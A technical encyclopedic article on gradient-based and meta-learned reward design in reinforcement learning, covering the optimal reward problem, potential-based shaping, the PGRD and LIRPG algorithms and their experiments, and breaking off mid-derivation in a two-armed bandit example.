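# Gradient-based and meta-learned reward design for reinforcement learning agents

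## The designer's reward, the agent's reward and the two loops of learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called reward. Usually, one reward function both specifies what the designer wants and drives the agent's learning. Gradient-based and meta-learned reward design separates these two roles. The designer keeps one reward as the measure of success, and an algorithm searches for a different training signal (another reward, a loss function or a complete learning rule) that produces agents which score better on that measure. Researchers posed the problem in this form around 2009, using tiny grid worlds and brute-force search. By 2025, the search for better training signals had produced DiscoRL, a learning rule that matches or beats hand-designed ones on the game benchmarks Atari, Procgen and Crafter, as *From Single-Agent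 Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) describes.

### States, returns and the policy gradient

At each time step $t$ the agent observes the state $s_t$ of its environment, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. This setup is a Markov decision process. The agent's policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and its parameters $\theta$ are usually the weights of a neural network. The return from step $t$ adds up the rewards from there on:

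$$G_t = \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i$$

The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The agent tries to maximise $J(\theta)$, its expected return from the start.

Some methods learn a policy by estimating values. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and the Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Q-learning, used in most early experiments on reward design, keeps a table of Q-value estimates for the best policy and usually takes the action with the highest estimate in the current state.

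Policy-gradient methods instead move $\theta$ directly uphill on $J$. They rest on a theorem that Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved for any Markov decision process:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Here $d^\pi(s)$ is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits state $s$. The theorem works in practice because the formula contains no term for how a change of policy shifts that frequency, so the agent can estimate the gradient from the states it happens to visit, without a model of its environment. The usual sampled version is a single line:

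$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. An action that preceded a high return becomes more probable, in proportion to the return. Single returns are noisy, so most implementations subtract an estimate of $V^\pi(s_t)$ from $G_t$, which a second network, the critic, supplies. The subtraction leaves the expected gradient alone, because the probabilities of all actions in a state always sum to one, but it can cut the variance a great deal. The difference $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is the advantage of action $a$.

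Reward enters the update only through $G_t$. The theorem holds for any rewards the designer chooses, and the policy will learn to increase the return they define. These rewards don't have to be the ones the designer uses to judge the result.

### The optimal reward problem

Two rewards need separate names. The objective reward measures what the designer wants; many papers call it the extrinsic reward. The learned reward $r_\eta$, with parameters $\eta$, is what the agent trains on or plans with, and many papers call it intrinsic, after the psychologists' term for doing something for its own sake. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, states the designer's task as an optimisation. In the notation used here:

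$$\eta^{*} = \arg\max_{\eta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, G^{\text{obj}}(h) \;\middle|\; h \sim M\langle A(\eta) \rangle \,\right]$$

$M\langle A(\eta)\rangle$ denotes agent $A$ with reward $r_\eta$ acting in environment $M$, $h$ is the resulting history, and $G^{\text{obj}}(h)$ is its objective return. The learned reward affects the quantity to be maximised only through the agent's behaviour.

If the set of candidate rewards includes the objective reward, the best candidate cannot do worse than the objective reward, by the definition of a maximum. A search that stops early or works from noisy estimates may still choose a reward that does worse.

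Sorg's Fish-or-Bait world shows how a reward other than the designer's can do strictly better. It is a 6 × 6 grid with worms in one corner, fish in another and barriers to walk around. Eating a worm earns the designer 0.04 and eating a fish earns 1.0, but the agent can catch a fish only if it has carried a worm across the grid without eating it. The agent is a Q-learner that takes a random action 10% of the time and lives for a fixed number of steps. Sorg tried lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps and, for each, searched by brute force for the best rewards for eating a fish, eating a worm and eating nothing.

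The agent needs roughly 12,000 steps to learn to fish. With a lifetime between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it can learn the skill but has too little time left to benefit from it. The best reward in that range is positive for worms and negative for fish, the reverse of the designer's own ranking. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward is high for fish and negative for worms, which stops the agent from eating its bait. An agent trained on the objective reward, even with the most helpful constant added, turns to fishing only when its lifetime reaches about 40,000 steps, and beyond that point its objective return stays about 450 units below that of an agent trained on the best reward. The best reward also depends on how often the agent acts randomly. When Sorg raised the share of random actions, the switch to fishing came at longer lifetimes, since the agent was more likely to eat the worm on the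 way.

He built the world to display the effect, so the size of the gap means little, but the mechanism is general. The Q-learner is a bounded agent because it has too little experience to find the best policy for the reward it receives. Other agents lack memory, computation or an accurate model. A reward that misstates the designer's preferences can partly offset such limits. An agent without limits gains nothing from such a reward, because the objective reward already leads it to the highest possible expected objective return. Sorg checked this with a planning agent in a foraging maze where food is always within 8 steps of look-ahead. Redesigned rewards helped when the agent looked fewer steps ahead (except at depth zero, where it acts at random whatever the reward), and the benefit vanished at depth 8. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, replaced brute-force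 search with gradient ascent for finding such planners' rewards.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

Solving the problem takes two nested processes, an arrangement called meta-learning. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2024) gives the standard definition. In the inner loop, a learning algorithm interacts with one task and produces a policy for it. In the outer loop, a second algorithm uses data from many inner loops to adjust the parameters of the first. The outer loop maximises a quantity called the outer objective. One agent's whole training run, from random initialisation to the end, is called a lifetime. The two loops can use different information. In that paper's experiments, the outer loop has a detailed objective reward during meta-learning, while the agents get only a sparse one at evaluation time.

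The simplest outer loop tries many reward functions and scores each one. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues scored 54,000 reward functions by how much food a Q-learner ate over simulated lifetimes in a grid with two boxes. The boxes stood in different corners in different environments, and the agent could eat only in the moment after it had opened a closed box. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best reward function penalized hunger beside a half-open box (−0.01) less than ordinary hunger (−0.05), so agents learned to reach the boxes and open them before food appeared. The outer loop thus selected a reward that reflected what was true in every environment, that opening boxes leads to food, while agents learned the locations of the boxes in their own environment through the inner loop.

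*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), which introduced the optimal reward, had earlier reported a similar experiment. Drinking water did not count toward the objective, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. Every reward that beat the best one based on eating alone included a penalty for thirst. The penalty had to be about the right size, because some rewards made drinking so attractive that the agent neglected its food.

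When $\eta$ is the weights of a neural network, there are too many possible settings to enumerate. One alternative is to use the meta-gradient, the derivative of the outer objective with respect to $\eta$, taken through the agent's own updates. Another is to use evolution strategies, a family of search methods that sample several settings of $\eta$ from a distribution, run the inner loop with each, and use the scores to update the distribution (*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

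Long lifetimes are difficult for gradient methods, so most of them optimize a surrogate objective that covers only the next one or few inner updates. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, change $\eta$ after every policy update. The algorithm in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) unrolls a series of inner updates for each change to $\eta$ and adds a learned estimate of the objective reward remaining in the lifetime.

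The outer loop requires a lot of computation because each of its data points is a stretch of an agent's training. *GREMLIN* (2026), a scaled-down version of the DiscoRL procedure, trains 32 agents in parallel, replaces each after a lifetime of 100,000 to 1 million steps, and tunes their update rule as they train. It then freezes the rule and tests it by training new agents with it for 4 million steps. Discovery took 224.8 million steps, compared with about 34.2 billion for Disco57, one of DiscoRL's own rules.

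### What the outer loop can tune

The hand-written policy-gradient algorithm has several parts, and $\eta$ can take over more or less of it.

- The reward: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t^{\eta}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. Here $G_t^{\eta}$ is a return that includes learned rewards, and everything else stays as people wrote it. In the method of Zheng and his co-authors the policy climbs the sum of the objective reward and a weighted learned reward, while $\eta$ moves only to raise the objective reward.
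- The loss: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_\eta(\theta; \mathcal{D})$. The outer loop now chooses the whole formula $L_\eta$ that turns experience $\mathcal{D}$ into a number for gradient descent to lower. That formula need not contain a return at all.
- The update rule: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + f_\eta(\theta, \mathcal{D})$. The outer loop chooses the procedure that maps experience to a change in the parameters.

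The distinction between a learned loss and a learned update rule is not sharp. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) searches over complete update rules written as programs, but each program is built around a differentiable loss, and the policy architecture, optimiser and training loop stay fixed. In DiscoRL, a neural network supplies the targets for the agent's outputs. The rules that *GREMLIN* compares still use Adam, a standard optimiser, to turn gradients into parameter changes.

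Giving $\eta$ more freedom enlarges the search space and makes the result harder to interpret. With a learned reward, one can still ask which return the agent is maximising and compare it with the designer's, but an agent that follows a learned update rule may not be maximising any return that someone could write down.

### Shaping, demonstrations and preferences

Designers used reward shaping, the practice of adding bonuses to an agent's reward, long before anyone learned such bonuses automatically. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that early attempts had unpredictable effects on the optimal policy. The best-known case, recounted in lecture slides by Klassen (2016), is a simulated bicycle from 1998. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius and collected the bonus on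 each lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell found the cure in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, call it the potential, and give the agent this bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A policy is then optimal with the bonus exactly when it is optimal without it. Along a path of $H$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel and the discounted bonuses sum to $\gamma^{H}\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$, so without discounting, a bicycle that returns to its starting point earns no net bonus. Shaping lowers the optimal Q-value of every action in state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, so the ranking of the actions does not change. A bonus of any other form can change the optimal policy in some environment.

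Such a bonus gives the learner a head start without changing the optimum. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a Q-learner with the bonus makes the same updates as one without it whose initial Q-values are higher by $\Phi(s)$, provided both have the same experience. The constant that Sorg added to the objective reward in Fish-or-Bait amounts to shaping with a flat potential, so the agent that lost there already had the simplest kind of shaping.

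The optimal reward problem drops the requirement that the reward preserve the optimal policy. That guarantee matters less for a bounded agent, which may never reach the optimal policy. Potential-based shaping gives the same total bonus to any two paths of equal length with the same start and end, whereas a general reward can favour one of them. Sorg proved that potential-based rewards therefore express strictly fewer preferences over behaviour than rewards in general. For some agents, the best reward may still be a potential-based one.

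Two other lines of work learn rewards from people. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed demonstrations. In preference-based training, which is common for language models, people choose which of two outputs they prefer, and a reward model is fitted to their choices. In both cases the human data are evidence about what somebody wants, and a reward model is wrong if it misrepresents that. Several rewards are usually consistent with the data, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) analyses when this ambiguity matters for the intended use. In the optimal reward problem, by contrast, the objective is given, and the learned reward need not resemble it. Two learned rewards are equally good solutions if they lead the agent to the same expected objective return.

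The two kinds of learning can be combined by using a reward model fitted to human preferences as the objective for an outer loop. Any error in the reward model then becomes an error in the outer objective. Sorg illustrates the problem of a wrong objective with a driving agent whose designer rewards arrival and punishes crashes, then finds the agent driving on the shoulder because the reward did not penalize it. He deliberately sets this problem aside by assuming that designers understand their own preferences. That assumption is central to the dispute over whether learning the reward lowers the risk of specifying the wrong goal.

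## Gradient ascent on the reward of a planning agent

Brute-force search needs a new lifetime for every reward it tries, and it doesn't use what the designer knows about how the agent works. In 2010 Sorg and colleagues published Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD), an algorithm that avoids both problems for agents that plan. It changes the reward slightly after every time step of a single lifetime, and as far as they knew it was the first method to do so.

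Before each action, a planning agent uses a model of its environment to look some steps ahead, and it favours the actions that lead to the highest return under its current reward. If the model and the planning procedure stay fixed, the reward alone determines how probable each action is. The reward parameters $\eta$ are then also policy parameters, so a policy-gradient method can tune them. PGRD learns only $\eta$ and has no separate $\theta$.

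By the chain rule, the gradient of the objective return with respect to $\eta$ has two factors. One is the effect of the action probabilities on the objective return, which ordinary policy-gradient methods estimate from experience. The other is the effect of $\eta$ on the action probabilities, and computing it requires differentiating the planner.

### One time step of PGRD

The agent receives an observation $o_t$ and keeps an internal state that summarizes its history, for example by recording the time since it last visited each place. The learned reward is a weighted sum of features, $r_\eta(o,a) = \eta^\top \phi(o,a)$. The features may also depend on the internal state, which the formulas here omit. Each time step has six parts.

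1. The agent plans. Using its model $T(o' \mid o,a)$ of which observation follows which, it computes a Q-value of depth $d$ for every action:

$$Q^d(o,a) = r_\eta(o,a) + \gamma \sum_{o'} T(o' \mid o,a)\, \max_b Q^{d-1}(o',b), \qquad Q^0(o,a) = r_\eta(o,a)$$

2. It draws an action $a_t$ from a softmax distribution, $\mu(a) = e^{\tau Q(a)} / \sum_b e^{\tau Q(b)}$. The larger $\tau$ is, the more reliably the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.
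3. It takes the action and receives the objective reward $r_{t+1}$ and the next observation.
4. It updates a vector called the eligibility trace: $z_{t+1} = \beta z_t + \nabla_\eta \mu(a_t) / \mu(a_t)$.
5. It updates the reward: $\eta_{t+1} = \eta_t + \alpha_t\,( r_{t+1} z_{t+1} - \lambda \eta_t )$.
6. It updates its internal state.

At depth 0 the agent compares only the immediate rewards of its actions. (Depths here are one lower than in Sorg's maze experiment, where depth zero meant no planning at all.)

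The ratio in the fourth part equals $\nabla_\eta \log \mu(a_t)$, the direction in which changing the reward makes the action just taken more probable. The trace is a decaying sum of these directions. With $\beta = 0.9$, an action taken ten steps ago counts about 35% as much as the latest one. When objective reward arrives, the fifth part moves $\eta$ towards rewards that would have made the recent actions more likely. The term $\lambda \eta_t$ keeps the parameters bounded by pulling them towards zero.

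PGRD takes most of this from OLPOMDP, an older policy-gradient method. *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter, Bartlett and Weaver, 2011; first published in 2001) describes it in full. OLPOMDP uses the same trace and also updates its parameters at every step, but it stores a policy directly, whereas PGRD computes one by planning. At planning depth 0, the "reward" is just a score for each action that feeds a softmax, so PGRD is the same as OLPOMDP. This gives the experiments a natural baseline, a policy gradient without planning.

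PGRD also inherits OLPOMDP's trade-off in choosing $\beta$. A trace that decays quickly misses the delayed effects of actions, which biases the gradient estimate, while one that decays slowly makes the estimate noisy, with a variance that grows as $1/(1-\beta)^2$. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) shows that the bias is small once $1/(1-\beta)$ exceeds the environment's mixing time, roughly the time until the starting state stops mattering. Updating at every step can also slow learning. On a three-state test problem, Baxter and colleagues needed about 1,000 steps with OLPOMDP to get close to the best policy, and about 100 with a version that collected a careful gradient estimate before each update. Sorg and his co-authors chose OLPOMDP for its simplicity, and other policy-gradient methods could replace it.

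### Differentiating the planner

For a softmax policy, the derivative of an action's probability is

$$\nabla_\eta \mu(a) = \tau\, \mu(a) \Big[ \nabla_\eta Q(a) - \sum_b \mu(b)\, \nabla_\eta Q(b) \Big]$$

A change in the reward makes an action more likely when it raises that action's Q-value by more than the average change across actions, weighted by how often the agent takes each one. The 2010 paper prints this formula without the weights $\mu(b)$, which is almost certainly a misprint. The probabilities always sum to one, so their derivatives must sum to zero, and without the weights they generally don't. Sorg's dissertation includes the weights, as does the 2010 paper's source for the formula, *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2012), which first appeared in 2007.

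What remains is the gradient of the Q-values, and it follows a recursion of its own:

$$\nabla_\eta Q^d(o,a) = \nabla_\eta r_\eta(o,a) + \gamma \sum_{o'} T(o' \mid o,a) \sum_b \pi^{d-1}(b \mid o')\, \nabla_\eta Q^{d-1}(o',b)$$

with $\nabla_\eta Q^0 = \nabla_\eta r_\eta$. Here $\pi^{d-1}$ picks the action with the highest $Q^{d-1}$. The recursion has the same form as planning, except that the gradient of the reward replaces the reward and the planner's chosen action replaces the maximum. Since the reward is linear in its features, $\nabla_\eta Q(a)$ is simply the discounted total of the features that the planner expects to meet after taking $a$. The agent can compute it in the same pass as the Q-values, at an extra cost that grows linearly with the number of reward parameters. The planning itself costs far more: a full look-ahead tree grows exponentially with depth.

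If two actions tie for the maximum, the Q-value has a kink and no unique gradient. Either action gives a valid subgradient, which is one of the slopes that fit at the kink. Neu and Szepesvári proved this, along with the recursion for unlimited planning, while working on inverse reinforcement learning. PGRD uses the same derivative to increase objective return rather than to imitate an expert.

An example with a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, shows why the planner's derivative matters. The agent earns an objective reward of 1 for every step it starts at C, where the food is. Going left at A leaves the agent at A. The planner has depth 1, with $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\tau = 10$. From A, it counts the reward for the current action and for the best action in the next cell, so the reward at C is one step beyond its horizon. Both actions therefore score zero, so the agent goes right with probability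 0.5.

Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for going right at A. Going right then scores 0.1, and going left scores $0.95 \times 0.1 = 0.095$, because the agent stays at A and can collect the bonus one step later. The gap is only 0.005, so the probability of going right rises only to $1/(1+e^{-0.05})$, about 0.51. With the same bonus at both A and B, going right scores $0.1 + 0.095 = 0.195$ and going left scores 0.095, so the probability of going right is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, about 0.73.

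PGRD takes account of this. Let $\eta_A$ and $\eta_B$ be the two bonuses, both just above zero. The gradient of the Q-value at A with respect to $(\eta_A, \eta_B)$ is $(1, 0.95)$ for going right and $(0.95, 0)$ for going left. When the agent goes right from A, the trace therefore gains

$$10 \times 0.5 \times (0.05,\; 0.95) = (0.25,\; 4.75)$$

If food follows, this part of the trace raises the bonus at B nineteen times as fast as the bonus at A. The next step, from B, adds almost nothing, because the food is in range there and the agent already goes right nearly every time. The misprinted formula would give $(-9.5, 0)$, which lowers the bonus at A and leaves the bonus at B unchanged.

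### Convergence, and rewards that dictate a policy

Sorg and colleagues proved that PGRD's reward parameters converge, with probability one, to the stable equilibria of

$$\frac{d\eta}{dt} = \widetilde{\nabla}_\beta U(\eta) - \lambda \eta$$

where $U(\eta)$ is the long-run average objective reward per step and $\widetilde{\nabla}_\beta$ is the slightly biased gradient that the trace estimates. An equilibrium will usually lie near a local maximum of $U$, so the theorem does not promise the best reward.

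The proof assumes a fixed model, finitely many environment and internal states, $\lambda > 0$, and step sizes that shrink neither too fast nor too slowly ($\sum \alpha_t = \infty$ and $\sum \alpha_t^2 < \infty$). It also assumes that, for every $\eta$, the environment and internal state together settle into a single long-run distribution wherever the agent starts, and that the algorithm never lands exactly on a kink. The theorem is a reason to expect sensible behaviour in the paper's experiments, but it does not cover them. All four use a constant step size and $\lambda = 0$, with hard limits on the reward parameters instead, and in two of them the agent learns its model as it goes.

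Another theorem concerns which policies PGRD can express. One might worry that a planner with a bad model rules out good behaviour whatever the reward. It does not, provided that the reward is a table with a separate entry for every observation and action. Pick any scores $q(o,a)$ that the agent should end up with, and set

$$r_\eta(o,a) = q(o,a) - \gamma \sum_{o'} T(o' \mid o,a)\, \max_{a'} q(o',a')$$

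An unlimited planner adds the subtracted term back when it looks ahead, so its Q-values equal $q$. Softmax scores can produce any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, and can approximate any other policy arbitrarily closely. A suitable table therefore exists for every model, however wrong, but this doesn't guarantee that gradient ascent will find it.

Such a table may not be a reward in any useful sense. In the corridor, suppose the desired score is 1 for going right and 0 for going left in every cell. The formula then gives a reward of 0.05 for every step right and −0.95 for every step left. These rewards do not depend on the model or the food. If the food moves to A, the agent will keep walking right until further training changes the table, even with a better model. When the best score differs from cell to cell, the table also contains corrections for the errors of one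 particular model, so fixing the model can make the policy worse.

Sorg regards this freedom as an advantage, since a designer can use the reward to specify what to do, how to do it, or something in between. That is true, but a table that dictates the policy is better described as a policy stored as a reward, and it loses the main benefit of giving a planner a reward, which is that behaviour adapts when the model or the environment changes. A table doesn't have to end up like this, but PGRD's objective doesn't prevent it, because the objective depends only on how the agent behaves. Restricting the features does more to keep the reward meaningful, and the first of the four experiments gives some idea of how.

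### Four experiments

Three of the experiments use a foraging world, a 3 × 3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors with walls between them. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. Moves go astray 10% of the time. The objective is the number of worms eaten per step. In each experiment, Sorg and his co-authors compared agents that adapt their reward with fixed-reward agents of the same planning depth. They picked the best step size and trace decay for each adaptive agent from a grid of values. This slightly favors the adaptive agents, because the fixed ones had nothing to tune.

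In the first experiment the agent sees everything and learns a correct model, so its only limit is its planning depth, which ranges from 0 to 6. The results matched those of Sorg's maze experiment. Over 130 trials of 5,000 steps, adapting the reward helped significantly at every depth below 6. It made no difference at depth 6, where the worm is always within range. Deeper planning also helped at any given amount of experience.

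The experiment used two kinds of reward. The first was a full table with 324 entries, and agents using it approached the best possible return at all planning depths. The second had only four features: the objective reward, a constant, and two measures of how long ago the agent had last visited a location or taken an action there. With these features, agents of depth below 3 never reached the best return, but agents of depth 3 to 5 reached it faster than they did with the table. A reward for revisiting neglected places leads a short-sighted planner from corridor to corridor until the worm comes into range. It clearly works as a reward here, because it specifies which places are worth reaching and leaves the route to the planner, so an agent that cannot plan benefits little from it.

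The second experiment gave the agents a fixed, wrong model in which the walls between the corridors were missing. The reward was again a full table, but it started from small random values because starting from the objective reward led to very poor exploration. Over 36 trials, agents at every planning depth shown eventually reached the best return, as the theorem about tables suggests they could. But the wrong model slowed learning more than tenfold, and deeper planning made it slower still. The depth-0 agent, which ignores the model, learned fastest. When the reward is a full table and the model is bad enough, planning only makes it harder to improve the policy by adjusting the reward parameters.

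In the third experiment, the agent could see the worm only when standing on it, but it built its model as if it could see everything. The model therefore predicted worms at all the corridor ends, in proportion to how often the agent had found them there. With the objective reward, agents that looked ahead now did worse than the depth-0 agent. With the four-feature reward and PGRD, they did better. Over 260 trials, adaptation helped a little at depth 0 and much more at greater depths. Sorg's dissertation adds that the full table performs poorly here because it contains nothing about the past. The second and third experiments suggest that the choice of features matters more than the number of policies those features can express.

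The last experiment used Acrobot, a standard test in which a two-link arm hangs from a fixed shoulder and the agent can apply torque only at the elbow. The objective reward is 1 whenever the tip rises one arm's length above the shoulder, after which the arm returns to rest. The agent had a perfect model, but raising the tip that high takes far more steps than it could plan ahead. On average over 80 trials of 50,000 steps each, adapting the reward worked better than using the objective reward, and PGRD at depth 6 outperformed OLPOMDP. The designers had already supplied much of a good reward function, because the reward features included the height of the tip, which earlier researchers had used as an objective.

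### From small grids to Othello and Atari

Full look-ahead trees are too large for most problems, so a common substitute is UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search. UCT simulates a limited number of trajectories from the current state, favouring actions that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried. It then scores each available action by the average return of the trajectories that began with it. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) extended PGRD to UCT and to Sparse Sampling, a simpler planner that samples a few possible next states for each action.

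They compared it with the usual remedy for short look-ahead in game programs, adding an estimated value for the state where the simulation stops. Sorg shows in his dissertation that these leaf values are equivalent to potential-based rewards, so they too are less expressive than rewards in general. When a full search is limited only by its depth, using the optimal value function as the leaf value corrects for that limit, and no reward can do better. UCT also makes errors inside the tree, because it samples few trajectories and many of them follow poor actions. A reward can offset some of these errors because it applies at every step of a simulated trajectory, not just at the end.

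Sorg tested this on Othello, a board game with about $10^{28}$ possible positions. The reward had 64 weights, one per square, and the opponent was a UCT planner with the objective reward. With a look-ahead of 2 moves, learned rewards did no better than learned leaf values. At 16 moves they beat every leaf value he tried, and at 32 they were statistically indistinguishable from the best one. Sorg suspects that 100 simulated trajectories per move were too few for such long look-ahead, so neither method could correct the planner's estimates. The gradient for UCT is also approximate, because it ignores how the reward affects which trajectories the planner simulates.

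Guo, Singh and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search*, took the method to Atari video games. Earlier versions of PGRD relied on features that people had written by hand. Guo and his co-authors used a convolutional neural network that computes a bonus for each action from the last four screen images, and the planner maximises the bonus plus the change in score. For a reward at step $h$ of a simulated trajectory that began with action $b$, the derivative is short:

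$$\frac{\partial \log \mu(a_t)}{\partial r} = \big(\mathbf{1}[a_t = b] - \mu(b)\big)\, \frac{\gamma^h}{n(b)}$$

where $n(b)$ is the number of trajectories that began with $b$, and the bracketed indicator is 1 if $b$ is the action the agent took and 0 otherwise. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in neural networks, carries this derivative back to the network's weights. When the action turns out well, training raises the bonus along the trajectories that began with it and lowers it along the others. Plain PGRD was too noisy for this, and the network's weights could diverge. Subtracting a running average from the objective reward before each update solved the problem.

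The team trained the bonus for up to 5,000 games or a million steps on each of 25 Atari games, then froze it and played 20 more. It improved UCT significantly on 18 of the 25. Computing the bonus raised the time per decision from 200 to 300 milliseconds, so the paper also compares it with UCT planners that spend extra time on searching twice as deep or simulating twice as many trajectories. The learned bonus beat both on 15 of the 18 games. These mean scores show the range of outcomes:

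| Game | UCT, score only | UCT, deeper or wider search (the better one) | UCT with learned bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarGunner | 21,050 | 33,000 | 826,785 |
| Q*Bert | 2,706 | 6,444 | 47,599 |
| Breakout | 48 | 516 | 746 |
| Asterix | 11,700 | 99,728 | 60,353 |
| Space Invaders | 1,488 | 2,154 | 1,824 |
| Centipede | 4,450 | 4,076 | 3,987 |

Where the bonus helped, it seems to have done so by rewarding or penalizing actions before their consequences affected the score. In Q*Bert, a character that steps off the pyramid falls for many frames before losing a life, with no change in score during the fall. The learned bonus was negative for the step off the edge. In Ms. Pacman, it was negative for staying on course towards an enemy and positive for turning away. Guo and colleagues chose these examples by watching play, so they illustrate what the network can learn but do not show how much of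 the gain came from such bonuses.

The gains on the best games are far too large to be noise in the 20 test games. The comparison of computing time is less convincing because it leaves out training, where a million decisions at 300 milliseconds each take about 83 hours. The paper also reports only one trained bonus per game, so its standard errors don't measure how much the result would vary between training runs. The outer objective was not quite the quantity reported, because the objective reward in training counted every gain in score as +1, whatever its size, while the evaluation used the actual score.

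These are early results, and PGRD is no longer the usual way to learn a reward. It needs an agent that looks ahead in a model, and on Atari the game emulator served as a perfect model. As Zheng and colleagues pointed out in 2018, the planner never learns, since experience changes only its reward. Most later agents learn their policies, so tuning their rewards by gradient requires a meta-gradient. Dabney and Barto (2010) had already computed one in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization* for a small learner with a table of Q-values. Zheng and colleagues' 2018 method computed one for neural network policies, and later work such as *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* is closer to that method than to PGRD.

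## Differentiating through a learning step to improve the reward

A new reward changes a learned policy only through later updates, whereas a planner responds to it immediately. The outer loop therefore needs the derivative of an update. Zheng and colleagues worked out this derivative for policy-gradient agents in 2018, in an algorithm called LIRPG (Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient).

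### The one-step meta-gradient

At each time step the agent receives the objective reward $r_t$ plus a learned reward $r_\eta(s_t,a_t)$, multiplied by a fixed weight $w$. Its return is therefore

$$G_t^{\eta} = \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\big( r_i + w\, r_\eta(s_i,a_i) \big)$$

Each iteration starts with an episode under the current policy $\pi_\theta$. The agent then takes an ordinary policy-gradient step on the combined return:

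$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha \sum_t G_t^{\eta}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Next, the outer loop adjusts $\eta$ to raise $J(\theta')$, the expected objective return of the updated policy. The learned reward can affect $J$ only by changing $\theta'$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\eta J(\theta') = \left(\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \eta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\theta'} J(\theta')$$

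The first factor follows from the update itself. The old parameters $\theta$ count as constants here, and the objective rewards do not depend on $\eta$, so only the learned rewards contribute:

$$\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \eta} = \alpha w \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \left( \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, \nabla_\eta r_\eta(s_i,a_i) \right)^{\!\top}$$

Raising the learned reward at step $i$ moves $\theta$ in a direction that makes the action at that step, and the actions leading up to it, more probable. The meta-gradient update raises that reward if this direction agrees with $\nabla_{\theta'} J(\theta')$, the direction that improves the objective return, and lowers it if the two conflict.

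Estimating $\nabla_{\theta'} J(\theta')$ in the usual way would require a second episode, played by the updated policy. To avoid doubling the amount of experience, Zheng and his co-authors reuse the first episode with an importance-sampling correction:

$$\nabla_{\theta'} J(\theta') \approx \sum_t G_t^{\text{obj}}\, \frac{\nabla_{\theta'} \pi_{\theta'}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $G_t^{\text{obj}}$ is the return from objective reward alone. Each term equals the usual policy-gradient term for $\pi_{\theta'}$ multiplied by the ratio $\pi_{\theta'}(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. If the update raised an action's probability from 0.2 to 0.3, the new policy would take that action 1.5 times as often in that state, so the recorded action counts 1.5 times. The correction is incomplete, since the new policy would also reach different states and act differently afterwards.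 For a small update the error should be small too. One of the reviewers of Zheng and colleagues asked whether the ratio could make the gradient too large. It could if an update made a rare action much more common, which is another reason to keep the updates small.

Finally, $\eta$ moves a small step along the estimated meta-gradient, and the next iteration begins from $\theta'$. The procedure fits inside a single training run, but its horizon is short because the meta-gradient leaves out the current reward function's effect on updates after the next one.

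### A bandit with two arms

The smallest possible example has one state and two actions. Arm 1 pays an objective reward of 1 and arm 2 pays nothing. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and picks arm 1 with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, starting at 0.5. Suppose the agent trains only on the learned reward, which is $\eta$ for arm 1 and zero for arm 2, and takes exact gradient steps of size 1. Its expected learned reward is $\eta p$, so

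$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, p(1-p), \qquad J(\theta') = p', \qquad \frac{dJ(\theta')}{d\eta} = p'(1-p') \cdot p(1-p)$$

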